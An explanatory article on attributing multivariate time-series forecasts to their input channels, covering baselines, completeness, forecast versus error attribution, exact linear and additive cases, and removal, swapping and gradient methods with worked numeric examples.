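# Attributing Multivariate Time-Series Forecasts to Their Input Channels: Methods, Limits and Tests

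## What is being explained when a forecast is divided among its input series?

A multivariate forecaster predicts future values of a series from the recent history of several series. An electricity company might forecast the next hour's demand from past demand, temperature readings and a holiday calendar. Many such models are large neural networks whose output is a number with no explanation. Channel attribution splits that number into one share for each input series. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, describes why a grocer would want this. Ordering too much wastes perishable stock and ordering too little empties the shelves, so a buyer who sees a high forecast wants to know whether it comes from a rising trend, a running promotion or the usual weekly pattern.

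### The forecaster and its inputs

Each input series is a channel. The target is the series whose future the model predicts, and its own past usually serves as one of the channels. The model reads a fixed stretch of recent values, the input window. *NVExplain* (2026), which proposes a way to explain forecasters without retraining them, starts from a compact statement of the set-up:

$$f: \mathbb{R}^{C \times L} \to \mathbb{R}^{C \times H}$$

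Here $C$ is the number of channels, $L$ is the number of time steps in the window, and $H$ is the horizon, or how many time steps ahead the forecast reaches. The input is a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each time step. Each entry is a cell, and its lag is the number of time steps between the observation and the forecast. This version of $f$ predicts every channel, though many forecasters predict only one.

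The grids can be large. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik, 2020) explains forecasts of a drugstore chain's sales, each made from 30 days of 10 series, or 300 cells. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that takes up to 8,192 past time steps and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, meaning it is pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training.

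A covariate is a channel included to help with the forecast, such as temperature or a holiday flag. Ansari and colleagues separate covariates whose future values are known (holidays, planned promotions) from those available to the model only up to the present. This distinction affects what a channel's contribution means. Kechyn's sales forecaster receives promotions as a past-only channel, so any share of the forecast attributed to that channel comes from promotions that have already run. Tomorrow's promotion cannot appear in the plot because it is not in the model's input.

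Attribution also requires a single number to divide, but most forecasters produce many, so the analyst has to pick one target and one step of the horizon. Chronos-2 outputs a set of quantiles instead of one estimate, so the analyst must also pick a quantile. A channel that widens the range of likely outcomes may greatly affect the 99th percentile but barely affect the median.

### A small example

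Take a forecaster simple enough to write on one line. It predicts the next hour's electricity demand from demand now and from the temperature at two weather stations, A and B:

forecast = 100 + 0.6 × (demand now − 100) + 2 × (temperature at A − 10) + 0 × (temperature at B − 10)

With three channels and one time step, the grid has three cells. Demand is now 110 and both stations read 14, so the forecast is 114. In an ordinary hour, demand is 100, both stations read 10, and the forecast is 100. The attribution should explain where the extra 14 came from.

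The next section does the calculation. What matters first is what the 14 is. It is a departure from a baseline, the reference input against which a method measures contributions, and here the baseline is the ordinary hour. A contribution is the signed share of that departure that a method assigns to a channel. Writing $X$ for the actual input, $X'$ for the baseline and $\phi_c$ for the contribution of channel $c$, the usual requirement is

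$$\sum_c \phi_c = f(X) - f(X')$$

In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list this requirement as completeness. In the example, the contributions must add up to 14, not 114, because the first 100 belongs to the baseline rather than to any channel.

The choice of baseline determines how much there is to explain. Suppose the operator instead compares with the same hour yesterday, when demand was 108 and both stations read 13. The forecaster gives 110.8 for that input, which leaves only 3.2 to divide. Neither baseline is wrong. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as a vector of zeros, the average input, or random draws from the training data. Some channels, however, have no natural baseline. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, note that if the baseline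 for a holiday flag is "not a holiday", the flag's contribution is exactly zero on every ordinary day. They also note that a day-of-week channel has no meaningful baseline, because every sequence of weekdays appears equally often in the data.

### What the sign means

The sign of a channel's contribution shows whether it raises or lowers the forecast relative to the baseline forecast. It does not show whether a higher value of the channel would have produced a higher forecast. For example, Hertel and colleagues explain an early December forecast of electrical load in south-western Germany in which the cold first days give temperature a positive contribution. Warmer readings on those days would have made that contribution smaller.

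In that case a reader who knows about heating will not go wrong, but this does not hold in general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2022 paper, proves that under methods satisfying completeness and a second common condition, linearity, two models can share the same attribution and still behave quite differently when the input changes. Even a contribution of zero does not, in general, mean that the forecast is insensitive to the channel. A contribution is a channel's share of the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast, so an operator who wants to know what the forecast would be at 15 degrees should put 15 degrees into the model.

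Some scores have no sign. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a widely used neural forecaster, has a built-in layer that weights its inputs and produces an importance value for each. Hertel and colleagues observe that these values do not show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. The values also do not add up to the departure from a baseline, so we cannot use them to answer the question about the 14.

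### One forecast or the average of many

A local explanation covers a single forecast, while a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset and is usually computed by averaging many local explanations. Averaging signed values can hide a channel's influence. In the German load data, the channel for the month raises a forecast that starts on 1 December 2019 and strongly lowers one that starts on 17 December. Hertel and colleagues explain the first effect by noting that the model's input window still includes a week of November. The two values largely cancel when averaged, which makes the month appear not to matter. Global plots therefore tend to average absolute values, which avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect.

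Averages across series also hide how uneven the reliance is. Kechyn compared the average size of the attributions on promotion days with that on other days in 40 series of grocery sales. The median ratio was 1.02 and only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2, but a few very high ratios pulled the mean up to 2.70. The mean suggests that the model relies heavily on promotions, so it would have been a poor guide for a buyer ordering one item in one shop.

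### The forecast or its error

The attributions discussed so far divide the forecast, but its error can also be divided, and plots of the two can look identical. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a framework that makes the difference easy to see. Many attribution methods hide some of the inputs, run the model on the rest, and record a value. If that value is the prediction, the contributions explain the prediction. If it is the loss (a measure of how far the prediction fell from the true outcome), the same calculation gives contributions to the model's accuracy.

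Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, build a method of the second type for forecasters. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. For a set $S$ of visible cells, with every other cell at its training mean, the value is

$$v(S) = -(y - \hat{y}_S)^2$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\hat{y}_S$ the forecast from the visible cells. The contributions add up to the value with everything visible minus the value with everything hidden. A positive contribution means that the cell reduced the squared error, and a negative one that it made the error worse.

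In the demand example, suppose demand turns out to be 120. The forecast of 114 missed by 6, a squared error of 36, while the baseline forecast of 100 would have missed by 20, a squared error of 400. The readings' contributions to accuracy therefore add up to 364. If demand turns out to be 104 instead, the squared error is 100 with the readings and 16 without them, so the contributions add up to −84. The forecast is 114 in both cases, so its departure from the baseline is still 14, and any division of that 14 stays the same.

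Error attribution has to wait until the outcome is known. Zhao and colleagues call their method retrospective and say it does not explain why the model made a given prediction. An operator looking at the next hour's forecast can therefore get only an attribution of the forecast itself. *Learning from mistakes*, a study of process-based environmental models, partly avoids the wait by training a second model to predict the first one's errors and then explaining the second model's output. This method divides the expected error among the inputs, and the second model still needs past outcomes to learn from.

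Dividing a forecast among its inputs and dividing its error among them can give different results on real data, because a predictor can change the forecasts a good deal without making them more accurate. In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) divided the error of US inflation forecasts among the predictors, using only periods outside the training data. They also measured how much each predictor mattered to the models' predictions within the training data. They found important discrepancies between the two, and used simulations to examine whether overfitting, breaks in the economy's behaviour or changes in the predictors' volatility might explain them.

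Sign conventions also vary. In *TempShap*, the value is the negative of the error, so a positive number marks an input that improved the prediction. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) divides the loss itself, for a model that predicts mortality, so a positive number marks an input that made the prediction worse.

### Three questions a reader may bring to the plot

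A person looking at a chart of contributions may want to know which channels this model used, which channels help to predict the target, or what drives the target in the world. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these questions well by asking what would make a channel count as irrelevant.

If the question is which channels the model used, a channel is irrelevant when changing it never changes the output. This depends only on the function $f$, so establishing it requires no data. Station B is irrelevant in this sense because its coefficient is zero.

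If the question is which channels help prediction, a channel is irrelevant when the best forecaster without it does as well as the best forecaster with it. Raskutti and colleagues define the relevance of channel $j$ as $R^*_{-j} - R^*$, the lowest expected loss achievable without the channel minus the lowest achievable with it. This difference depends on the loss function and the family of models allowed, and it can't be determined from a single trained model. Suppose that temperature helps to predict demand and that the two stations usually agree. Station B then scores close to zero, because a forecaster without B can still use A. But a forecaster without A would do better with B, even though the model in the example ignores B. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) therefore ask separately whether a variable is informative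 by itself and whether it adds anything once the others are known. They argue that no single importance score can answer both questions.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model uses a channel that has no predictive value. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*, written for environmental researchers, gives an example in which a model trained on a small dataset assigns noticeable importance to variables that are pure noise. The attribution correctly describes the model, which has learned a false relationship.

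A channel is irrelevant to what drives the target if setting it to a different value from outside would leave the target's distribution unchanged. If a technician warms the thermometer at station A by one degree, for example, the forecast rises by 2 but nobody's electricity use changes. A change in the actual weather might well change demand, but the forecaster's formula is not evidence either way. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

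A division of the forecast addresses the first question, relative to the chosen baseline. A division of the error on new data helps answer the second, but only for the model being studied. Kechyn's promotion channel shows how much the answers can differ. Kechyn interprets the attributions as showing that the model makes little use of promotions for most series. Adding the channel lowered the forecast error slightly, from 0.6137 to 0.6102 on the scale used by the competition that supplied the data. Kechyn says that a large attribution would mean that the model relies on the promotion channel, not that promotions cause sales. Likewise, a small attribution does not show that promotions have little effect on sales. Shoppers may respond strongly to a promotion that starts tomorrow, but this model has no information about it.

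## When can each channel's contribution be calculated exactly?

The extra 14 in the demand example is easy to divide because the forecaster is linear: it multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. With $x_{c,\ell}$ for the value of channel $c$ at lag $\ell$, such a forecaster has the form

$$f(X) = b + \sum_{c,\ell} \beta_{c,\ell}\, x_{c,\ell}$$

Subtracting the forecast for the baseline input $X'$ cancels the constant $b$:

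$$f(X) - f(X') = \sum_{c,\ell} \beta_{c,\ell}\,(x_{c,\ell} - x'_{c,\ell})$$

Each term on the right involves only one cell, so that cell's contribution is its coefficient times its difference from baseline. Resetting that cell alone to its baseline value would change the forecast by the same amount, whatever values the other cells hold. The order in which we reset the cells therefore makes no difference, and there is only one sensible way to divide the total.

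### Building the plot

Demand is 10 above its baseline and has a coefficient of 0.6, so the target's own history contributes +6. Station A is 4 degrees above its baseline and has a coefficient of 2, so it contributes +8. Station B is also 4 degrees above its baseline, but its coefficient is zero, so it contributes 0. The contributions sum to 14, which equals the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast.

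All three contributions are in the unit of the forecast, say megawatts, so it makes sense to compare 6 with 8. Comparing the coefficients 0.6 and 2 makes no sense, because the first is in megawatts per megawatt and the second is in megawatts per degree. If the operator switched to Fahrenheit, station A's coefficient would fall to about 1.11 and its departure would grow to 7.2, but its contribution would still be 8.

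A common way to draw the result is a waterfall chart, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended.

| Bar | Calculation | Length | Runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | forecast for the ordinary hour | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Station A | 2 × (14 − 10) | +8 | 100 to 108 |
| Own history | 0.6 × (110 − 100) | +6 | 108 to 114 |
| Station B | 0 × (14 − 10) | 0 | stays at 114 |

Only a bar's length and direction carry information. If we put own history first, station A's bar would run from 106 to 114 and still be 8 long. Many charts leave out the baseline bar and start every other bar at zero, so the reader has to find the baseline elsewhere. If the baseline were the same hour yesterday, own history would contribute only +1.2 and station A +2. A channel that the model uses can also have a bar of zero length, as station A would whenever it read 10 degrees.

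Forecasting software draws these charts automatically. *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the Python forecasting library Darts, uses them to explain forecasts of electricity consumption in Zurich. A tutorial from Nixtla, the company behind the NeuralForecast library, does the same for airline passenger numbers, with a chart that rises from a baseline of 396.092 to a forecast of 412.804. Both tutorials label the baseline E[f(X)], the usual notation for an average forecast. In Darts, the baseline is the average forecast over a reference sample, which is the training data by default (the tutorial uses the test data). The label is misleading in NeuralForecast, because its default method uses the forecast for an all-zero input as the baseline.

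Nixtla also checks that the baseline and the contributions add up to the forecast, and finds that they do to within 0.1%. According to the tutorial, they don't add up under one of the library's scaling options, so the check is worth repeating on any new model.

One of the most useful charts for showing many forecasts at once plots an input's contribution against its value, with one dot per forecast. For a linear model, such as the one in Darts, the dots fall on a straight line whose slope is the input's coefficient.

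### What a sum over lags hides

Real input windows have more than one time step, and a channel's bar is the sum of the contributions from all its lags. Suppose a forecast includes 3 times the change between a channel's last two values, which are 8 and then 10 above baseline. The latest value contributes 3 × 10 = +30, and the previous value contributes −3 × 8 = −24. The channel's bar is therefore +6, although the absolute values of the two contributions total 54.

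Both numbers are correct. The +6 is how far the forecast would fall if the channel's whole history went back to baseline, which is usually what a reader of a per-channel plot wants to know. The forecast is also very sensitive to each reading, which the +6 does not show. If the newest value is wrong by 1, the forecast is wrong by 3, half the size of the bar. And if the channel had stayed level at 10 above baseline, its bar would be zero, even though the model would be using it just as much.

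The total of 54 also has a weakness, because it depends on how the analyst encodes the inputs. If we gave the same model the latest value and the latest change instead of the last two values, the forecasts would be identical. But the change would have a coefficient of 3 and a value of 2, the latest value would have a coefficient of zero, and the absolute total would be 6. The signed sum is 6 under both encodings, so it is the safer number for a channel's bar. A plot of the separate lags beside it shows any cancellation.

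This cancellation is common in practice. The linear model in the Darts tutorial uses the past 24 hours of consumption. In its forecast for the second hour ahead, the five oldest hours contribute about +3,936, −9,165, +589, +3,806 and −82. These sum to about −917, while their absolute values sum to about 17,577. Darts keeps every lag in a separate column (72 here, counting the hour of the day and the day of the week), so the user has to add up the contributions of each channel's lags to get one bar per channel. Nixtla shows the chart both by lag and by channel.

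One observation's contributions can also be summed across every forecast that uses it. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, propose using this sum to detect events. They applied it to a neural forecaster of household electricity use, where surges in the summed contributions of the separate meters lined up with appliances turning on. These sums can cancel in the same way. In the model that uses 3 times the latest change, a value 10 above baseline contributes +30 to one forecast and −30 to the next, so the sum is zero, as it would be for a jump of any size.

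### More than one step ahead

A vector autoregression is a linear model that forecasts every channel from the recent values of all channels. The first-order version uses only the latest value of each, and its one-step forecast is $k + A x_t$, where $x_t$ is the vector of latest values, $k$ is a vector of constants and $A$ is a matrix of weights. The entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $A$ is the weight of channel $j$ in the forecast of channel $i$.

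To forecast two steps ahead, we put the one-step forecast back into the same formula:

$$k + A(k + A x_t) = k + Ak + A^2 x_t$$

The constants cancel against the baseline forecast as before. Repeating the step $h$ times gives the contribution of channel $j$ to the forecast of channel $i$ at horizon $h$:

$$\phi_{j \to i}(h) = (A^h)_{ij}\,(x_{t,j} - x'_{t,j})$$

Take a chain in which z feeds x with weight 0.4 and x feeds y with weight 0.5. With the channels in the order y, x, z,

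$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.20 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If z is 10 above its baseline, it contributes nothing to the forecast of y one step ahead and +2 to the forecast two steps ahead. The current value of x contributes to the one-step forecast but not to the two-step forecast, because the next value of x depends only on z. The two-step plot therefore shows z as the only contributor and does not show that its influence passes through x.

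Channels usually depend on their own past too. If each of the three also carries over half of its own last value, the weight of z in the forecast of y is 0 one step ahead, then 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25 two to five steps ahead. An analyst who explained only the next step would conclude that z is irrelevant, even though its influence is largest three and four steps ahead. The same method covers models with more lags if we treat the lagged values as extra channels.

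Some linear forecasters learn separate coefficients for each horizon instead of applying a one-step model repeatedly. The Zurich model, which forecasts 24 hours, is one of these. The contributions to each forecast hour can be calculated exactly without matrix powers. A heatmap of these contributions shows that many past hours contribute most to the forecast for the same time on the following day.

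### Covariates and past errors

Villani and colleagues set out to give closed formulas for the whole family of classical linear models. For an autoregression, they arrive at the formula above, a coefficient times a departure. They derive it as a Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over all orders of revealing the inputs. Every order gives the same contribution here, so there is no need to compute the average. The same formula applies to covariates because they enter a linear model in the same way.

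The printed formula needs a small correction for models of several series. For covariate $i$, it uses the coefficient in row $i$, column $i$ of the matrix, which covers only the covariate's effect on series $i$. The covariate's contribution to the forecast of series $j$ should be calculated with the coefficient in row $j$, column $i$. The same applies to the series themselves, so the coefficients for one series' effect on another are all off the diagonal.

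The result for moving-average models has a more serious problem. These models forecast from their own recent errors. In the simplest case, with a baseline of zero, $y_t = \varepsilon_t + \gamma \varepsilon_{t-1}$, where $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is the error in the last forecast. To express the forecast in terms of observed values, the proof replaces $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ with the first difference $y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}$. The two are equal only if the forecast of $y_{t-1}$ was $y_{t-2}$, which is not generally what a moving-average model forecasts.

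Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the series stays at zero for a long time before reading 8 and then 10. The model's forecast for the 8 was 0, an error of 8. Its forecast for the 10 was 0.5 × 8 = 4, an error of 6, so its next forecast is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Using the first difference instead of the error would give 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1. The 10 would then contribute +5 and the 8 would contribute −4, which add up to 1 instead of the model's forecast of 3.

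The correct route is to replace each error with the observation minus its forecast, again and again. When $\gamma$ lies between −1 and 1, this gives

$$\hat{y}_t = \gamma y_{t-1} - \gamma^2 y_{t-2} + \gamma^3 y_{t-3} - \dots$$

The contributions are now +5 and −2, which add up to 3. So exact contributions exist for moving-average models, but they depend on the whole history rather than a fixed number of lags. The formulas that Villani and colleagues give for mixed models contain the same error whenever the model has moving-average terms. Their results for autoregressions with covariates but no moving-average terms hold once the matrix entries are corrected.

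### One learned function per channel

A forecaster does not have to be linear for its channel contributions to be exact. It is enough that the forecast is a sum with one term per channel:

$$f(X) = b + \sum_c g_c(x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the whole recent history of channel $c$, and $g_c$ can be any function. Resetting channel $c$ to its baseline $x'_c$ lowers the forecast by $g_c(x_c) - g_c(x'_c)$, regardless of the other channels' values, so this difference is the channel's contribution. The subtraction is necessary because the forecasts determine each function only up to a constant. For example, adding 5 to one function and subtracting 5 from another leaves every forecast unchanged.

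*Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (Bussmann, Nys and Latré, 2020) presents a model of this kind, called NAVAR, with one small neural network for each channel. The model was first tested on three artificial series linked by known functions, including a cosine, an absolute value and a sine. The learned functions were close to the true ones, and nearly flat for pairs of series with no link.

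NAVAR allows interactions between lags of the same channel, but not between channels. In a second artificial dataset, one series is the product of another series' values two and four steps earlier. NAVAR can learn this product, and the channel's total contribution is still exact, but there is no unique way to split the product between the two lags. Bussmann and colleagues could only hide the older lags and see how the channel's contributions changed. The contributions varied much more once lags 2 and 4 were included.

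For a single series, the result is a readable plot of each channel's contribution over time. In simulated gene data, the forecast for one gene depends mostly on that gene's own past until near the end of the series, when two other genes lower the forecast further.

Bussmann and colleagues use the standard deviation of the contribution over time to decide whether one series influences another. They measure success by AUROC, the chance that a real link scores higher than a false one (0.5 is guessing). On simulated nonlinear systems of 3 to 20 series, the basic version of NAVAR scored between 0.86 and 0.89, against 0.66 to 0.72 for a linear vector autoregression. On linear climate simulations it only matched the vector autoregression, at 0.80, and a different linear method reached 0.95. On the simulated gene data it beat every method in the comparison, but its best scores ranged from about 0.60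 to 0.72. All of these scores measure how well NAVAR finds links, not how accurately it forecasts.

A single score also discards most of what makes the model interpretable. In *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) trained NAVAR on four artificial systems in which the effect of one series on another was linear, began only beyond a threshold, levelled off, or changed direction. The average scores were 0.63, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.63. They then set all lags of the source series to one fixed value, recorded the average change in the forecast, and repeated this across a range of values. The resulting curves clearly distinguished the four cases.

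They found similar differences in a model of 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries. Judicial constraints on the government and freedom of association both have scores of about 0.1 for their influence on clean elections. But the curve for judicial constraints is flat at low levels and rises only above a threshold, which neither the score nor a bar for a single year could show.

An additive model is easy to read, but it cannot represent interactions between channels. If cold weather raises electricity demand more on working days than at weekends, the model must still use one temperature curve for both. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, relax this restriction in a model called GATSM. It transforms each cell separately, weights the time steps, and sums the resulting terms to produce the forecast. However, the terms are not fully separate, because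 the model computes the weights from all the channels together.

Suppose a demand reading has a transformed value of 10, and the weight on its time step is 0.7 on a mild day and 0.9 on a cold one. Its term is then 7 on the mild day and 9 on the cold one. The difference of 2 is counted under demand, although only the temperature changed. GATSM's terms are exactly the numbers added in its final step, but unlike NAVAR's, they do not give the effect of resetting one channel.

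Across eight datasets, most of them classification tasks, GATSM had the best average rank of the 16 models tested. It trailed a Transformer, a standard neural network for sequences, where interactions seemed to matter. For air quality in Beijing, for instance, GATSM explained 58% of the variance, while the Transformer explained 71%. GATSM's curves also help readers spot suspicious behaviour. The predicted level of particulates starts to fall once sulphur dioxide passes a certain level, which contradicts what is known about air pollution. Kim and colleagues suggest that sparse data or a missing interaction is the cause.

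GATSM does less well at forecasting several steps ahead. In the paper's extended version, first posted in 2024, Kim and colleagues compare it with two specialised forecasters on electricity, traffic and weather data, and it has the largest error in all nine comparisons. For electricity 24 hours ahead, its error is 12.2%, against 10.8% for DLinear. Kim and colleagues class DLinear as a black box, but it is a linear model, so the formula at the start of this section gives its contributions exactly. DLinear is therefore both more accurate and more readable than GATSM on these datasets. But in its original design, DLinear forecasts each series from that series' own past, so it has no contributions between channels to explain.

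The extended version also tests GATSM on simulated tumour data, where chemotherapy is known to have ten times the coefficient of radiotherapy. GATSM correctly gave chemotherapy a much larger effect, though it explained 91% of the variance, compared with 96% for DLinear. Another additive design, *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026), combines contributions from short stretches of each series, including covariates, and its reported accuracy is comparable to that of recent forecasters.

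### The linear case as a yardstick

Most neural forecasters are not additive, but the linear case still helps in interpreting them because we know its contributions exactly. Naviglio and Lillo (2026) use it this way for ten US stocks in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*. They use two models, a vector autoregression and a neural network with three hidden layers, to forecast the next price change and the next signed trade volume (positive for purchases, negative for sales) from the last 20 values of both.

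In the vector autoregression, plotting the last volume's contribution against the last volume gives a straight line. Plotting it against the last price change gives a roughly flat pattern, with some tilt if the two inputs are correlated. For the network, a bend in the first plot therefore indicates a nonlinear effect, and a clear pattern in the second suggests an interaction. These are signs to follow up rather than proof, because the network's contributions are approximate.

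The volume channel's contribution jumps from negative to positive around zero and then levels off, and it hardly varies with the last price change. The price channel's contribution depends strongly on whether the last trade was a purchase or a sale. It pushes the forecast towards more movement in the direction of that trade if the trade left the price unchanged, and towards a reversal if the price moved.

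Naviglio and Lillo then wrote these patterns into a short formula that uses only the latest price change and volume. On new data, it forecast price changes better than the vector autoregression for all ten stocks and better than the network for seven. For Pfizer, it explained 8.5% of the variance, against 3.6% and 3.7% for the other two models. This is good evidence that the patterns in the plots are real, since a formula built on an artefact would be unlikely to forecast well. Part of the gain over the network, though, may come from having far fewer parameters to fit.

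The formula fits on one line, but its channel contributions are no longer exact because one term combines the direction of the last trade with the size of the last price change, and that term belongs to neither channel alone. The same problem arises in the demand forecaster if we add the term 0.1 × (demand now − 100) × (temperature at A − 10). The new term equals 4, which brings the total to divide among the channels to 18. If we move demand from its baseline first and the temperature second, demand gets 6 and station A gets 12. In the opposite order, demand gets 10 and station A gets 8.

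## How do removal and gradient methods score a channel in a neural forecaster?

Adding one interaction term to the demand forecaster gave us two equally valid ways to divide the 18 between its channels. A neural forecaster can have thousands of such interactions, and its formula is too long to analyze by hand. But we can change a channel and run the model again, or measure how steeply the forecast responds to that channel.

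A product of two channels is enough to show how the methods differ. Let $f = a \times b$, with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. The output is 6 and the baseline output is 0, so the difference to divide between the two channels is 6.

### Replacing a channel with a constant

The simplest method overwrites one channel and records the change in the forecast:

$$\phi_c = f(X) - f(X_{c \leftarrow r})$$

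Here $X_{c \leftarrow r}$ is the input with every value of channel $c$ set to the constant $r$. In the product, setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so each scores 6 and the two scores total 12, twice the output.

Each score correctly gives the effect of resetting that channel alone, but the two scores are not shares of the forecast. In the demand forecaster with the interaction term, resetting demand lowers the forecast by 10 and resetting station A lowers it by 12. These add up to 22, but resetting both channels lowers the forecast by only 18. The method scores each channel as if it were the last to move from its baseline, so it counts the interaction twice. The total can also be too small. If a forecaster uses the higher of two stations' readings and both read 14, resetting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

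*EDformer* (Chakraborty, Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2024) describes two versions of the removal method for a multivariate forecaster. Feature ablation removes one channel at a time, and feature occlusion masks parts of the input, for instance with zeros. Ozyegen and colleagues warn against using zeros in forecasting because a reading that is already zero then appears to contribute nothing, which would make no sense for a temperature of 0 degrees. However, many forecasters receive inputs rescaled to a training mean of zero, so zero is the average reading.

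Ozyegen and colleagues list other replacements: the channel's mean within the current window (the local mean), its mean over the whole series (the global mean), and noise at either scale. The choice matters when a channel has stayed unusually high. Suppose demand averages 100 over the whole series but 130 in this window, the latest reading is 135, and the forecast gives that reading a weight of 0.6. Replacing the reading with the local mean gives a score of 0.6 × 5 = 3, while the global mean gives 0.6 × 35 = 21. The first score covers only the reading's movement around the window's high level, so it leaves out the contribution of the level itself.

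### Swapping in the history from another date

Replacing a channel with a constant also removes its variation over time. Temperature rises by day and falls at night, but 24 copies of its mean have a daily range of zero, which no real day has. If the forecaster responds to the daily range, the resulting score would mix the effect of losing information with the network's reaction to an unfamiliar input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the same concern about altered images, where the output may fall only because the network saw nothing similar in training.

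One remedy is to fill the channel with its own history from another date. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, define the altered input for window $n$ and channel $j$ as

$$\tilde{X}^{(n)}_{k} = \begin{cases} X^{(\pi(n))}_{k} & k = j \\ X^{(n)}_{k} & k \neq j \end{cases}$$

where $\pi(n)$ is the donor, another window from the test data. The swapped-in temperatures still rise and fall as real temperatures do, but they no longer match what was happening in the other channels.

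To choose donors, Choi and colleagues shift a list of 512 test windows cyclically by at least an eighth of its length, so that no window receives a history from close by in the list. They repeat this with 16 different shifts and use the same shifts for every channel. The score is the average percentage increase in the forecast error:

$$I_j = \frac{100}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{L(\tilde{X}_{j,\pi}) - L(X)}{L(X)}$$

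Here $L$ is the error and $\Pi$ is the set of shifts. This score measures reliance, meaning how much the trained forecaster's accuracy depends on the channel.

Measuring the change in error avoids a cancellation that can occur when changes in the forecast are averaged. In the product example, suppose two donors supply values of 1 and 3 for $a$. The outputs are 3 and 9, so the average change from the original 6 is zero. But if the true outcome is 6, each swap raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

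Other work varies the procedure. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) swaps only a chosen stretch of a channel's history, so it can test when the channel matters. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (Ali, Sadykov and colleagues, 2026) permutes whole series, which preserves each series' dependence on its own past.

Swapping preserves the pattern within a channel but not its relation to the other channels, so the model may receive January temperatures alongside July demand. The donor windows also have to differ in the channel being swapped. If every window starts at the same hour of the day, swapping an hour-of-day channel changes nothing, and the channel scores zero however much the model depends on it.

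### Gradients and gradient times input

Gradient methods use the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the forecast changes as cell $i$ changes, with all other cells fixed. For the product $ab$, the gradient is $b = 3$ for channel $a$ and $a = 2$ for channel $b$. One backward pass through a neural network gives the gradients for all cells, so the method takes very little compute.

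For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that analysts of linear models routinely look at the coefficient multiplied by the input value, so the natural counterpart for a network is gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the product example, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 for $a$ and 3 × 2 = 6 for $b$, again a total of 12. Sarpong and Commey state that the scores add up to the output only if the model is linear, but they also add up for networks without constant terms that are built from linear layers and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most forecasters have constant terms, so the scores generally do not add up.

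Gradient scores have a more serious problem where the forecast has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives a score of zero although it is responsible for the whole output. A forecaster of heating demand could behave this way once every heater is running at full power, because one more degree of cold would not change the forecast even though the cold explains most of it.

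Gradients also have a problem specific to inputs with both channels and time steps. Zhao and colleagues, who developed TempShap, cite evidence that gradient-based maps confuse which channel matters with when it matters.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input, not just at the input. The method, integrated gradients, moves every cell in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way:

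$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The model receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. For the product, the inputs along the path are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient for $a$ is therefore $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so $a$ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for $b$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so $b$ also contributes 3 × 1 = 3.

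These contributions add up to 6. For any differentiable forecaster, they add up to the total change in the forecast, because they sum the small changes along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this property, completeness, gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Integrated gradients also handles the forecast that levels off, because the path crosses the part where the forecast was still rising. As before, a channel's bar is the sum over its cells.

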